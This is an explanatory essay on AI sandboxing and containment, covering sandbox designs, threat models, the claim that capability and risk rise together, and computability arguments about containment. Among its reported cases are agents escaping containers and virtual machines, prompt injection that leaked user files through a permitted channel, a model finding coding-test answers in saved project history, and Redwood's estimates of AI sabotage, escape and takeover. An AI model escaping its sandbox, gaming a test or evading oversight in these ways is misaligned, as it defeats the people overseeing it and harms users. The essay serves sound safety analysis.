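# Can a perfect sandbox for AI exist?

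## What is a sandbox, and what would make one perfect?

A sandbox is a computing environment that limits what a program inside it can read, change or reach. Engineers built sandboxes long before AI systems needed them, chiefly to run untrusted code, such as the small programs that web pages once loaded into a visitor's browser. *Sandbox*, an entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists several official definitions. The most general describes a controlled environment that keeps possibly malicious software away from all system resources "except those for which the software is authorized". The aim of a sandbox is containment, which means keeping a system's effects within a stated boundary, whatever the system tries to do.

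An ordinary program can calculate on its own, but to open a file or send data over a network it has to make a request, called a "system call", to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks the request against the permissions of the user who started the program, and the program normally has all of them. A downloaded game can therefore read the user's tax records, although it doesn't need them to run. A sandbox gives the program fewer permissions than the user has, or it has something other than the real kernel handle the program's requests.

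AI needs sandboxes mostly because of agents, which are models with tools for searching the web, reading files and running code. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model on its own can produce unsafe text, but a model with tools can turn a small error into an action. The model usually runs outside the sandbox. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how a control program receives the model's request, for example to run some code, and sends the command into the sandbox. The sandbox therefore limits the agent's actions but not the text that the model returns to a person.

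A sandbox also does not limit actions that take place outside it. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), sandboxing works only if every relevant effect passes through the sandbox. This condition is easy to miss. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives an everyday example in *Isolation Levels*, a manual page for its testing platform. Some companies that sell access to models also run web searches for the models on the companies' own servers, where the sandbox's network rules do not apply.

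### The main kinds of sandbox

A sandbox's limits hold only if everything they depend on is correct. NIST defines a *trusted computing base (TCB)* as the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. A sandbox's trusted base is its TCB plus the assumptions behind it, such as the assumption that nobody plugs in a network cable. The main kinds of sandbox differ in how much they share with the outside, and whatever they share belongs to the trusted base.

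The lightest kind of sandbox runs the program as an ordinary process and has the kernel refuse certain requests. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a current example for code that AI agents write. The user states which files, network connections and system calls the code may use. Sandlock turns the fixed part of this policy into kernel rules, and a small supervising program handles decisions that depend on what happens during the run. This adds little overhead and doesn't require administrator's rights. But the confined program still shares a kernel with everything else on the machine, and a bug in any part of the kernel it may call can let it bypass all the rules.

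A container gives a program its own view of the machine, with its own files, process list and network settings, which hides most of what lies outside. But it still uses the kernel of the host, the machine on which the sandbox runs. *Tracekit Box* (2026) says that a kernel bug in one container "is a bug in all of them". *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products and found that, seen from the inside, the ordinary container had the same kernel version as the host, while each virtual machine had a kernel of its own. Some operators reduce the risk from sharing a kernel with gVisor, a program that imitates a kernel and answers the container's system calls itself. METR notes that an attack written for the host's kernel then reaches the imitation instead. However, gVisor becomes part of the trusted base, and it still runs on the host's kernel.

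A virtual machine is a complete operating system, kernel included, running on simulated hardware. A program that takes over this kernel controls only the simulated machine. The virtual machine and its host still share the hypervisor (the software that divides up the real machine), the simulated devices, and the physical processor and memory. Designers try to keep this shared part small. *Tracekit Box* runs each job in a "microVM", a stripped-down virtual machine with few simulated devices and only the channels the host chooses to offer. Graphics processors are harder to isolate. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, an early survey of how to contain a human-level AI, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) warned that these chips share memory with the host and lack the protections that ordinary processors have. Ten years later, none of the hardened sandboxes on METR's platform can pass a graphics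 processor through to an agent, so a task that needs one runs in an ordinary container.

The sandbox reputed to be strongest is a separate computer with no network connection, which engineers call an air gap. The computer shares no running software with the outside, but it does share a building, a power supply and staff. Babcock and colleagues pointed out that developers may add connections to get round a technical problem, and that a program might signal to a nearby receiver through the radio noise its computation causes, a covert channel (a route that carries information though nobody intended it to). In a follow-up, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) stressed that disconnection does not protect the monitoring systems and hardware on the AI's side of the gap, which a program could tamper with.

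More separation makes escape harder, but no level of separation has prevented every escape. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) relays a warning from the security firm Trail of Bits that an off-the-shelf virtual machine will not hold a modern agent with strong hacking skills. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites incident reviews in which agents were able to escape from processes, containers and virtual machines.

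The ladder measures only how hard it is to break through to the host. AISI separately rates which tools the model may use and what it may reach over the network. A model in a virtual machine can be well isolated from the host and still have unrestricted internet access.

### Threats, channels and damage

Whether a sandbox is strong enough depends on what it has to withstand. A threat model states who or what might cause harm, with which abilities, and which routes the analysis considers. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's threat model, one operator runs untrusted code on machines the operator trusts. They exclude customers attacking one another on a shared service, leaks through the processor's internal workings, attacks on the software that manages the sandboxes, and live use of unpublished bugs. A product can do well on their measurements and still be the wrong choice for someone worried about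 one of the excluded routes. Babcock and colleagues considered a very different adversary, an AI that might be better than any human at finding flaws. They searched a public vulnerability database for the main sandboxing and virtualisation products, found critical vulnerabilities from the previous two years in every product they checked, and saw no reason to think that any of them would hold against such an AI.

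With an AI agent, it is not obvious who the adversary is. *How we contain Claude across products*, by Claude's maker, Anthropic, sorts the risks by origin. The user may misuse the agent, out of malice or because they do not understand the command they have asked for. The model may take a harmful step that nobody requested. An outsider may attack, either by conventional hacking or by prompt injection, which means placing text in what the AI reads so that it follows the outsider's instructions. These origins can combine. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher playing the attacker talked an employee into giving Claude harmless-looking instructions that included sending out secret credentials. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. The instructions came from the legitimate user, so the model had little reason to refuse.

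A boundary has the advantage of working the same way in all of these cases, while safeguards inside the model change only what the model tends to do. Anthropic observes that if credentials never enter the sandbox, nobody can extract them from it, whether the cause is a careless user, an inventive model or a thief.

But few useful agents can work behind a boundary with no openings. A permitted channel is a route across the boundary that someone deliberately leaves open because the work needs it. On METR's platform, a sandbox starts with no internet access, and the person running the test can allow access to one named address at a time, such as a public library of software packages. Each opening also increases the blast radius, the most damage the system could do with the access it has. Anthropic divides risk into the likelihood of a failure and the size of the damage, and reports that better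 training keeps lowering the likelihood while wider access keeps raising the possible damage. Claude's chat service runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, where Claude can do little damage but also can't work on the user's own files. Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent for office work, can work on a folder of the user's real documents, so it could also ruin them.

### Why AI developers use them

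Testers need sandboxes because they want to learn what a model can do before they know whether it is safe. To find out whether an agent can break into computer systems, for example, they have to let it try. Babcock and colleagues noted that the tests that would show whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe. Government guidance has begun to treat securing these tests as routine engineering. In *Securing AI testing environments*, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) tells organisations to begin with a threat model, to keep permissions narrow and quick to revoke, and not to rely solely on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards. The guidance followed a summer in which agents acted against real people during tests by AISI and others, and AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations.

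AI products use sandboxes partly because users pay too little attention to what they approve. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, at first asked the user's permission for each risky step. Users approved about 93% of the requests, and paid less attention the more requests they saw. Anthropic then added a sandbox of the lightest kind, in which the agent can write only inside the project folder and has no network access by default. Permission requests fell by 84%, because far fewer steps within those limits needed approval. However, *SideKernel* (2026) reports, on admittedly anecdotal evidence, that most people who use AI coding agents run no sandbox at all.

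### The requirements of 2016

Babcock and colleagues wrote before any of these products existed. Their subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at or above human level across most tasks, and they asked what researchers would need in order to test one without understanding it. They listed six things that a container should do:

1. Prevent unintended input and output. This rules out internet access, and also radio interference, deleted files still legible on a disk, and anything the AI could store from one test to the next.
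2. Protect logs and debugging information, so that researchers see the computation that took place and not a version the AI chose to show them.
3. Support reliable checks, including tripwires that shut the system down, which the AI can neither remove nor inspect in detail.
4. Make runs reproducible, so that the same inputs and the same random seed give the same behaviour again.
5. Allow a secure reset that returns the hardware to a pristine state after each test.
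6. Keep experiments on the same hardware from communicating with one another.

Much of this list concerns whether researchers can trust what they observe, rather than whether the AI can escape, so an air gap alone falls far short of meeting it. No software available in 2016 met all six requirements, though Babcock and colleagues thought that layers of existing techniques, with some new components, could. They also sorted containment measures by burden, from light (about as much trouble as adopting a software library) to heavy (a severe loss of usefulness). A year later they added that containment was a tool for testing systems until developers could give them better properties, not a long-term solution to AI safety.

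The first requirement is still relevant. AISI put an agent in a sandbox with no outside network access except to the language models it ran on, and told it to find out what it could about its situation. The agent worked out the name of the organisation, the full name of the person operating it and a timeline of their research, partly from names in ordinary network settings. Although nothing had escaped, the sandbox had let in information that nobody intended to supply.

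### Three readings of "perfect"

In the narrowest sense, a sandbox is perfect if no unauthorised effect crosses its boundary. This is NIST's definition carried out without error, so the program reaches only what is on a written list of permissions. That list may still be unwise. Claude Cowork had permission to contact Anthropic's own servers, which it needs to run, and an outside report showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude send a user's documents over that route to an attacker's account. Anthropic concluded that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated".

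A broader definition of a perfect sandbox requires that no harm results by any route, including through permitted outputs. A tight boundary alone can't achieve this, because the content it lets through can be harmful. For example, a swindler can ask for a persuasive letter and receive it as an ordinary reply, or a programmer may install code from the sandbox that contains a flaw nobody noticed. METR warns users in its manual: "Isolation bounds where the agent can go, not what it does".

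The most demanding definition of a perfect sandbox also requires that the system be as useful inside it as outside, with no residual risk of harm, meaning risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. How much the sandbox would have to preserve depends on the task. An agent that proves theorems may lose little without internet access, while one that books travel can't work without it. Anthropic expects some risk always to remain.

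Suppose a very capable AI runs on a computer in a locked and shielded room with no network connection, the shielding works, and nobody ever reads the screen or opens the disk. This sandbox is perfect on the narrowest reading, because no unauthorised effect crosses the boundary, and nobody outside comes to harm. It fails the most demanding reading because the AI is useless. Even if it found the cure for a disease, no patient would ever receive it. If one doctor reads one page of its output, the AI becomes useful, but that page is a permitted channel that can carry a mistake or a deception as well as the cure.

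## What does the claim that capability and risk rise together say, and why believe it?

The co-scaling claim says that an AI system's capability and its risk rise together, so no arrangement can keep all of the capability and remove all of the risk. It generalises from cases like that of the doctor who reads one page of the locked-up AI's output and receives both the cure and the danger through the same channel. If the claim is true, nobody can build a sandbox that is perfect in the most demanding sense. But people who call more capable AI more dangerous can mean quite different things, and evidence for one meaning may not support another.

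### A trend, a mechanism or a necessity

The weakest version of the claim is that more capable AI systems have so far been riskier, a trend that may or may not continue.

A stronger version of the claim is that capability and risk rise together because the abilities and access that make a system useful also make it dangerous. An agent that can find security flaws in a company's software can help the company fix them or help a thief break in. An assistant that can send email for its user can also send the wrong email. If this is right, the trend is not a coincidence and should continue wherever nothing counteracts the mechanism.

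The strongest version of the claim is that no arrangement could ever separate capability from risk, including arrangements nobody has thought of yet. Only this version rules out a perfect sandbox. Someone who accepts only the mechanism by which the two rise together can still hope for a sandbox that lets the useful work through and stops the harm.

The necessity version also claims both that some risk always remains and that the remaining risk grows with capability, even under the best safeguards. The first claim can be true without the second. Over the past century, airliners became faster and larger while the risk of any one flight fell, though never to zero. If AI followed the same pattern, no sandbox would be perfect, but capability and risk would not rise together.

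### The record so far

Much of the evidence for the trend consists of judgements by AI companies and their reviewers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates several catastrophic risks from the company's models. One is misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with access to important systems acts on aims its developers did not intend. The blog ai.rud.is noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that the rating for this risk rose from "very low" to "low". The change is small, and Anthropic allowed that the evidence might still support the old rating.

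The rating for chemical and biological weapons of known types also got worse, but because of a lapse in a safeguard rather than a gain in capability. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had discovered an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content.

METR's reviewers gave the trend stronger support when they explained why the risk was still low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic's rating mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and on the training meant to give models the right aims. The review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto publication, although it redacted nothing. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic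 Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also gave limited capabilities as one reason for agreeing that the risk was low.

The protection that limited capability provides weakens as models improve. A model that lacks the skill to sabotage a computer system unnoticed is safe in that respect whatever its aims, but its successor may have that skill. Anthropic's case for a low risk rating starts from the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong capabilities for doing harm unnoticed. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of this case, that the relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger.

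It is also getting harder to tell how much of this protection is left. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities needed for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. That month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. But the reviewers thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

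The trend has some support, but this kind of evidence can't produce a reliable curve. The ratings are words rather than measurements, they come from one company, and they describe estimated risk rather than actual harm.

### Why useful abilities can be dangerous

Anthropic divides risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Expected harm is roughly the product of the two. If better training halves the likelihood of failure while wider access triples the damage, expected harm rises by half.

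The likelihood of failure has become small in some tests. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark for prompt injection, attackers succeeded against its model Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5–6% of cases when they could make 100 attempts and adapt as they went. Access has also grown quickly. Anthropic would once have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. Twelve months later, its developers routinely gave Claude that much access and were more productive for it. Leaving an agent idle wastes more when it can do the work of a whole team, so the same improvement that makes failures rarer also gives people a reason to grant access that makes failures more damaging.

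The arithmetic doesn't determine whether the increase in damage outweighs the drop in the likelihood of failure. If training cut the likelihood of failure to a tenth while access doubled the damage, expected harm would fall by four-fifths. The account explains why risk might rise with capability and what a developer would have to do to prevent it.

Not all failures become rarer as models improve. Anthropic observes that more capable models misread situations less often but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often by getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Claude once looked through a software project's saved history to find the answers to a coding test. The comparison with airliners fails here because an airliner does not search for ways around its own safety systems. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* found that agents escape containers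 more often when the model is larger or has a bigger computing budget.

The worry becomes more serious if a model is actively working against its developers. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* calls this egregious misalignment. The research organisation expects it to become more likely as models do more of their reasoning internally, where nobody can read it, because developers would then find the misalignment harder to notice and train out.

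Redwood argues that AIs will also get more access as they become more capable. Companies keep AIs away from high-stakes work largely because the AIs aren't yet good enough at it. Once they are, companies will want to run them at massive scale with little supervision, because that will be very productive. Undermining human control is difficult, so a weak system would probably fail even if it tried. A stronger one could sabotage safety research without anyone noticing, or escape its developer's control, though it would still have to outcompete humanity to take over the world.

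Since several things get worse at once, Redwood Research expects risk to climb steeply around the point where AIs can replace much of human intellectual work. It offers some rough guesses:

- An AI that makes AI research three times as fast poses a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover.
- For an AI that makes it ten times as fast, the figure is about 5%.
- For one just able to automate AI research completely, it is 25%.

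By these estimates, increasing the speed-up from threefold to tenfold multiplies the risk by twenty. Redwood calls the guesses very uncertain. They apply to "basically unmitigated" risk, where the developer makes no special effort against hidden misalignment, so they don't show how much of the risk good safeguards could remove. Redwood also expects substantially less risk if models keep reasoning in text that people can read, so two equally capable models could pose quite different risks.

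Risk can rise with capability even when the model is not deceptive. Wibowo and Polyzos (2025), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, examine the parts of an agent one by one and argue that each part that adds capability also adds to the attack surface, the set of points at which an outsider can try to influence the agent. Long-term memory lets an agent learn from earlier work, but a false record planted in one session can mislead it in later ones. Even a routine in which the agent improves its work in response to criticism can be exploited by an attacker who is able to supply the criticism.

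Su, Luo and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, using a five-level scale. The scale runs from scripted bots that answer common questions and pose little security risk to imagined lifelong assistants with lasting goals, which might only appear to share human values. Su and colleagues call the relationship between an agent's capabilities and the risk from the whole system "inseparable".

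That word is stronger than the argument supports. Su and colleagues also propose a design for agents that would weigh risks before acting, which would be pointless if nothing could weaken the link between capability and risk. Wibowo and Polyzos recommend leaving predictable tasks to ordinary code and calling the language model less often. This shrinks the attack surface, and the user need not lose any capability, because ordinary code does such tasks at least as well as the model.

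In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argue that people face more risks as they give up more control to AI agents. They are more concerned with control than with ability, so they rank agents by how much the model decides. In the simplest systems, the program just prints the model's output. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between fixed steps, selects tools and how to use them, and decides how long to carry on. In the most autonomous systems, the model writes new code and runs it.

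Mitchell and colleagues reached this view by collecting descriptions of agents from products, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, then sorting the benefits and risks by the values at stake. For accuracy, the danger grows with each level. An error that is only a false statement on a screen at a low level can be a wrong choice of tool at a higher one, and a chain of compounding errors at a higher one still. For assistance, benefits and risks grow together. An agent that guides a blind person through a busy staircase is more helpful the less instruction it needs, but also more dangerous to rely on if it is wrong. This is good evidence that the mechanism is plausible across many kinds of harm, although Mitchell and colleagues did not count how often the harms occur at each level.

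### Can anything separate them?

All of these arguments concern what happens when capability grows and little else changes, but other things often do change. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a more capable AI is not automatically more dangerous. The danger from an AI acting on its own also depends on its autonomy, access, persistence and strategic skill, and on how weak the safeguards around it are. A person can also do severe harm with a system that has hardly any autonomy.

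They describe the relationship as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI(t) stands for what AI systems can do at time t that has serious consequences, and C_control(t) for the combined ability of developers, governments and technical systems to understand, restrict and interrupt them. If capability grows faster than control, the gap widens, though it may still leave a comfortable margin, and a constant gap may already be unsafe. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the formula is shorthand and nobody can calculate with it. It does separate control from capability, and a developer can work on the first without changing the second. Control can also fall for reasons unrelated to capability, as happened accidentally with Anthropic's faulty classifier.

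A defender of the co-scaling claim can reply that usefulness depends on access too. Claude Code, for instance, can use the files, command line and network connection of the user's computer, and Anthropic says that coding agents have "limited usefulness" without such access. If the same access creates both the risk and the usefulness, a developer can't remove the risk by removing the access and still keep the usefulness.

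This reply seems right about only some kinds of access. An agent that answers questions from a database needs permission to read the records. Permission to change them would add risk without helping it answer, and Anthropic notes that companies can use a read-only agent far more widely than one that can alter a live system. Claude Cowork can open a folder with permission to read only, to read and write, or to write but not delete. Each restriction prevents one kind of damage and hinders only users whose work needs the missing permission.

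Some permissions are both necessary and dangerous. An agent asked to rewrite a report must be able to change it, so it can also fill it with mistakes. A backup lets the user undo the damage, but only if the user notices it. The co-scaling claim is most convincing for work like this, where the same action can be useful or harmful and good results are hard to tell from bad ones. The share of an AI's work that fits this description varies from task to task, and we can determine it only by measuring how much restrictions reduce the AI's usefulness.

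Another reason the historical trend can't settle the question is that developers chose how past systems were run, and if Redwood is right, they give more capable systems more access. The trend therefore mixes the effects of capability and access, so we can learn little from it about a very capable model in a sandbox designed for it from the start.

Examples also cannot prove the necessity version, because it covers every possible arrangement and no number of leaky sandboxes can show that all of them leak. A single sandbox that kept a system fully useful and removed all risk would refute it. Proving it would take an argument about all arrangements, which is why some researchers have turned to proofs about what computers cannot compute.

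According to a more radical argument, restriction itself is to blame. When something blocks an agent's direct route to a goal, the agent tries other routes, and a more capable agent can find more of them. On this view, each new restriction makes the agent's behaviour less predictable, so adding restrictions as capability grows makes matters worse. This can happen when the rules have gaps, but the argument depends on another route always existing, which is disputed. If a boundary has no gaps, every attempt to cross it fails, however unpredictable the attempt. The argument is stronger when the work needs a permitted channel, because then at least one route exists by design.

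### Holding back, or capping the damage

People who accept the mechanism disagree about what to do. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems "capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". Such an agent could override human control. They prefer semi-autonomous agents, which leave people some control and offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

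One can reach this conclusion without the necessity version, by holding only that the risks of full autonomy outweigh its benefits and that nobody has safeguards good enough to change this. Coding agents already write and run new code every day, which puts them at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale. But a sandbox is a predefined constraint, so an agent that can't escape one is not fully autonomous under the definition. Whether the ban covers a particular agent may therefore depend on whether it can escape its sandbox.

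Anthropic instead argues that the downside of not using capable agents is growing, and it focuses on limiting the damage they can do. That makes sense if the limit can stay low while agents do more valuable work. But if the lowest achievable risk kept rising with capability, even the best limit would eventually allow too much damage.

Redwood Research expects serious misalignment to become plausible well before most of the danger arrives. It thinks efforts to persuade companies to adopt burdensome controls should concentrate on the later stage, when AIs are very capable and companies already use them heavily. It argues that the case for caution will be easier to make then because the AIs will be so obviously powerful. But if risk climbs as steeply as Redwood estimates, waiting could leave little time between a persuasive demonstration and serious danger.

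In practice, a company can hold back one model and limit the damage others can do. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that a model called Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage to be released. It expected to release similarly capable models more widely once defenders had strengthened critical computer systems and its own safeguards had matured. Delaying release was a way to reduce the risk without making the model less capable.

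## Does the theory of computation show that containment is impossible?

Computability theory is the branch of mathematics that studies which questions a computer program can answer. Its theorems hold for every possible program, however fast the computer. In 2016 researchers used one of the oldest of these theorems to argue that nobody can contain a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human.

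### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. A program that adds two numbers stops after a few steps, while a program that counts upwards from one until it reaches a negative number never stops. In easy cases like these, a programmer can tell by reading the code. The halting problem is to write a single program that takes any program and any input and always works out, in a finite time, whether that program would eventually stop on that input.

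Running the program and waiting is not such a method. If the program stops, we have the answer, but if it is still running after a year, it may stop later or never stop.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method exists for determining whether a program will eventually stop on a given input. Suppose someone had written a program, Halt, that always determined this correctly. Anyone could then use it to write a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program as its input. Contrary uses Halt to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If Halt's result is "it stops", Contrary loops for ever. If the result is "it runs for ever", Contrary stops at once.

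When Contrary is given its own text, it loops forever if Halt answers that Contrary will stop, and it stops if Halt answers that Contrary will run forever. Halt is wrong in both cases, so no program can always be right about halting.

Mathematicians call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no program can answer it correctly for every input. The term applies to the question over all inputs taken together, and the question may still be easy to answer for many of them.

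### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that a perfect test for harm would also solve the halting problem. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a revised version in 2021 with the same proof. Alfonseca and colleagues treat a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives data D about the state of the world and acts on the world according to its output. They then define two functions:

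- Harm(R, D) gives the answer "yes" if running R on D would harm humans, and "no" if it would not.
- Control(R, D) blocks R from running on D if Harm's answer is "yes", and lets it run if the answer is "no".

Under the paper's definition, a machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. A locked room that blocks everything does not count as containment, because it also blocks harmless actions.

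The proof has five steps:

1. Suppose that Harm exists and always gives the right answer in a finite time.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a program called HaltHarm that first runs T on I and then, once T has finished, performs an act that harms humans.
3. Running T harms nobody, because T only computes and has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm only if it gets past T, which happens exactly when T stops on I.
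4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. If the answer is "yes", T stops on I. If it is "no", T runs for ever.
5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Since no program can do that, Harm does not exist.

Control cannot exist either, because anyone could get Harm's output by checking whether Control let the program run. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that containment is "incomputable", meaning that no single procedure can do it correctly in every case.

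The impossibility proof assumes that the harmful act is well defined, takes a finite time and is available to the machine as an explicit operation. It also assumes that someone could write perfectly reliable control strategies in a precise programming language. These assumptions favour containment, since nobody has a precise definition of harm. The proof also requires that the superintelligence can run any program that any computer can run, and that the data it receives from the world can be as complex as any program's input. It uses Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory.

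A machine doesn't need to be intelligent to run any program. Apart from the limit on memory, a home computer from the 1980s could do it, so the theorem applies to that computer as much as to a superintelligence. The theorem also can't show that risk grows with capability, because a system either can run arbitrary programs or it can't.

### Rice's theorem and the traits of machines

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied soon after the journal version appeared. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that the core of the argument goes back to a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, meaning which output it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide, for every program, whether that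 program has the property. For example, no general test can tell whether a password checker accepts exactly one password.

The proof uses the same trick as HaltHarm. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives a short version. Take a program q that has the property, and suppose that a program that never produces any output lacks it. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then does whatever q does. If T stops, the new program computes the same thing as q, so it has the property. If T never stops, the new program never produces any output, so it lacks the property. A test for the property would thus reveal whether T stops. (If the program without output has the property, the same argument works with a q that lacks it.)

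Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. For example, anyone can count a program's lines to check whether it has fewer than a hundred.

Some researchers have also applied the theorem to intelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived, because no general test can detect whether a machine displays superintelligence. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves that, for any definition of artificial general intelligence that some agents meet and others don't, no program can correctly classify every possible agent.

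In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) disputes this use of Rice's theorem. Fox distinguishes semantic traits, which depend only on what a machine outputs, from syntactic ones, which also depend on how it produces that output. Rice's theorem covers only semantic traits. Fox suspects that intelligence is syntactic, because people would have thought ChatGPT less intelligent if it had taken a year over each reply, even if the replies had been the same. Containment may be syntactic too. A machine could write a secret into its memory, erase it and then give a harmless answer. Anyone watching the memory would learn the secret, although the output revealed nothing. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem can't settle whether a general test for containment exists, though he still expects that none does.

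Fox is right about what Rice's theorem covers, but the proof about harm relies directly on the halting problem instead. A similar construction poses a problem for Fox's own definition of containment. A program that runs T and then prints a secret will leak the secret if and only if T stops, as long as running T gives nothing away.

His point about speed is more damaging to the proof. If a machine has to finish by a known deadline, a checker can run it in isolation on a given input until the deadline and see what it does. This works for HaltHarm too, because if T is still running at the deadline, the program never reaches the harmful act.

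### One program or all programs

CSER's main objection is that engineers deal with particular programs, while the theorem is about all programs at once. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" then finishes is entirely predictable. Similarly, no method can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge in the journal version that many individual programs are predictable despite the halting theorem.

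One of their examples illustrates the objection. A busy beaver is the Turing machine that, among all those with a given number of internal states, writes the most symbols on a blank tape before it stops. No general procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, the best known machine with five states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others seemed to run for ever, though nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof, which showed that the best known machine was the five-state busy beaver. The general problem is still undecidable, but that did not prevent researchers from settling the five-state case.

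However, looking at one program at a time isn't always enough. HaltHarm is a single, fixed program that takes T and I as input. For any one input, it either does harm or doesn't, and someone may be able to prove which, but no procedure gives the right answer for every input. An AI that runs whatever programs it comes across presents the same problem.

CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. It argues that the problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and that a sensible AI would mostly run routines that are likely to finish and to help. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that such a restricted system would be very useful. They think a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need a fully general programming language and the state of the world as its input.

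Neither side proves its case, and the answer probably depends on the task. Coding agents write and run new programs all day, so a ban on unfamiliar programs would make them much less useful. A time limit would usually be less of a hindrance. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that a typical neural network always halts because it does a fixed amount of computation for each input. An agent made by running the network in a loop might never halt, but a counter that stops it after a set number of steps guarantees that it will.

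CSER also observes that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. Such programs are therefore unlikely to arise by accident, but an AI trying to hide what its code will do might write one. A checker that works on nearly all ordinary programs could still fail on the ones an adversary chooses.

### Refusing what nobody has proved safe

A container can block every harmful program if it is allowed to block some harmless ones too. For example, a checker could spend up to an hour looking for a proof that a program is harmless, and block the program if it finds none. If the definition of harm and the checker are both correct, no harmful program gets through. The checker always finishes, so the halting problem doesn't rule it out.

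By the same theorem, a container that blocks every harmful program must also block infinitely many harmless ones. If it blocked only finitely many, someone could add them to a list of exceptions, and the result would be the perfect test for harm that cannot exist. The theorem doesn't settle whether the blocked harmless programs would include valuable software or only programs that nobody would ever want to run.

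Designers can also start with programs that are easy to prove things about. Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems from a finite set of parts and operations that are proven to behave well, and combining them only in ways that preserve this good behaviour. This gives infinitely many systems that are guaranteed to behave well, even though no test can sort all possible AI systems into good and bad.

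Gumbau Mezquita discusses a version called proof-carrying code, in which the AI must attach a proof of safety to each action. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the checker can be simple and fast. But the AI can't take a safe action if the proof would be too long. Gumbau Mezquita describes a trilemma: no checker for highly general systems can approve everything safe, approve nothing unsafe and finish in a reasonable time. A container that blocks every doubtful action will block some safe ones.

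Alfonseca and colleagues also conclude that, in the best case, we would have to live with an arbitrarily small but positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. That is true of a procedure that must correctly classify every machine as harmful or harmless, but a container that may refuse machines can limit its errors to rejecting harmless ones. Even if some dangerous errors remain, an error rate that engineers can make as small as they like would not support the claim that risk must rise with capability.

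### Limiting effects instead of predicting them

Most sandboxes do not try to predict what a program will do. If a computer has no network connection, no program on it can send an email, and nobody needs to know whether the program would have stopped before sending one. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for every action an AI might request, but the proof does not cover whether the AI's words are harmful.

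HaltHarm is harmless in a sandbox like this. It can run T and, if T stops, try to carry out the harmful act, but the sandbox doesn't provide the operation it needs. The proof assumes that the machine has a harmful operation available, and a sandbox is meant to remove such operations.

The proof even relies on isolation. Its third step assumes that T harms nobody while it runs, because T has no contact with the world. Alfonseca and colleagues also accept that people could isolate an AI completely, for example in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. They object that humanity would then lose the AI's benefits.

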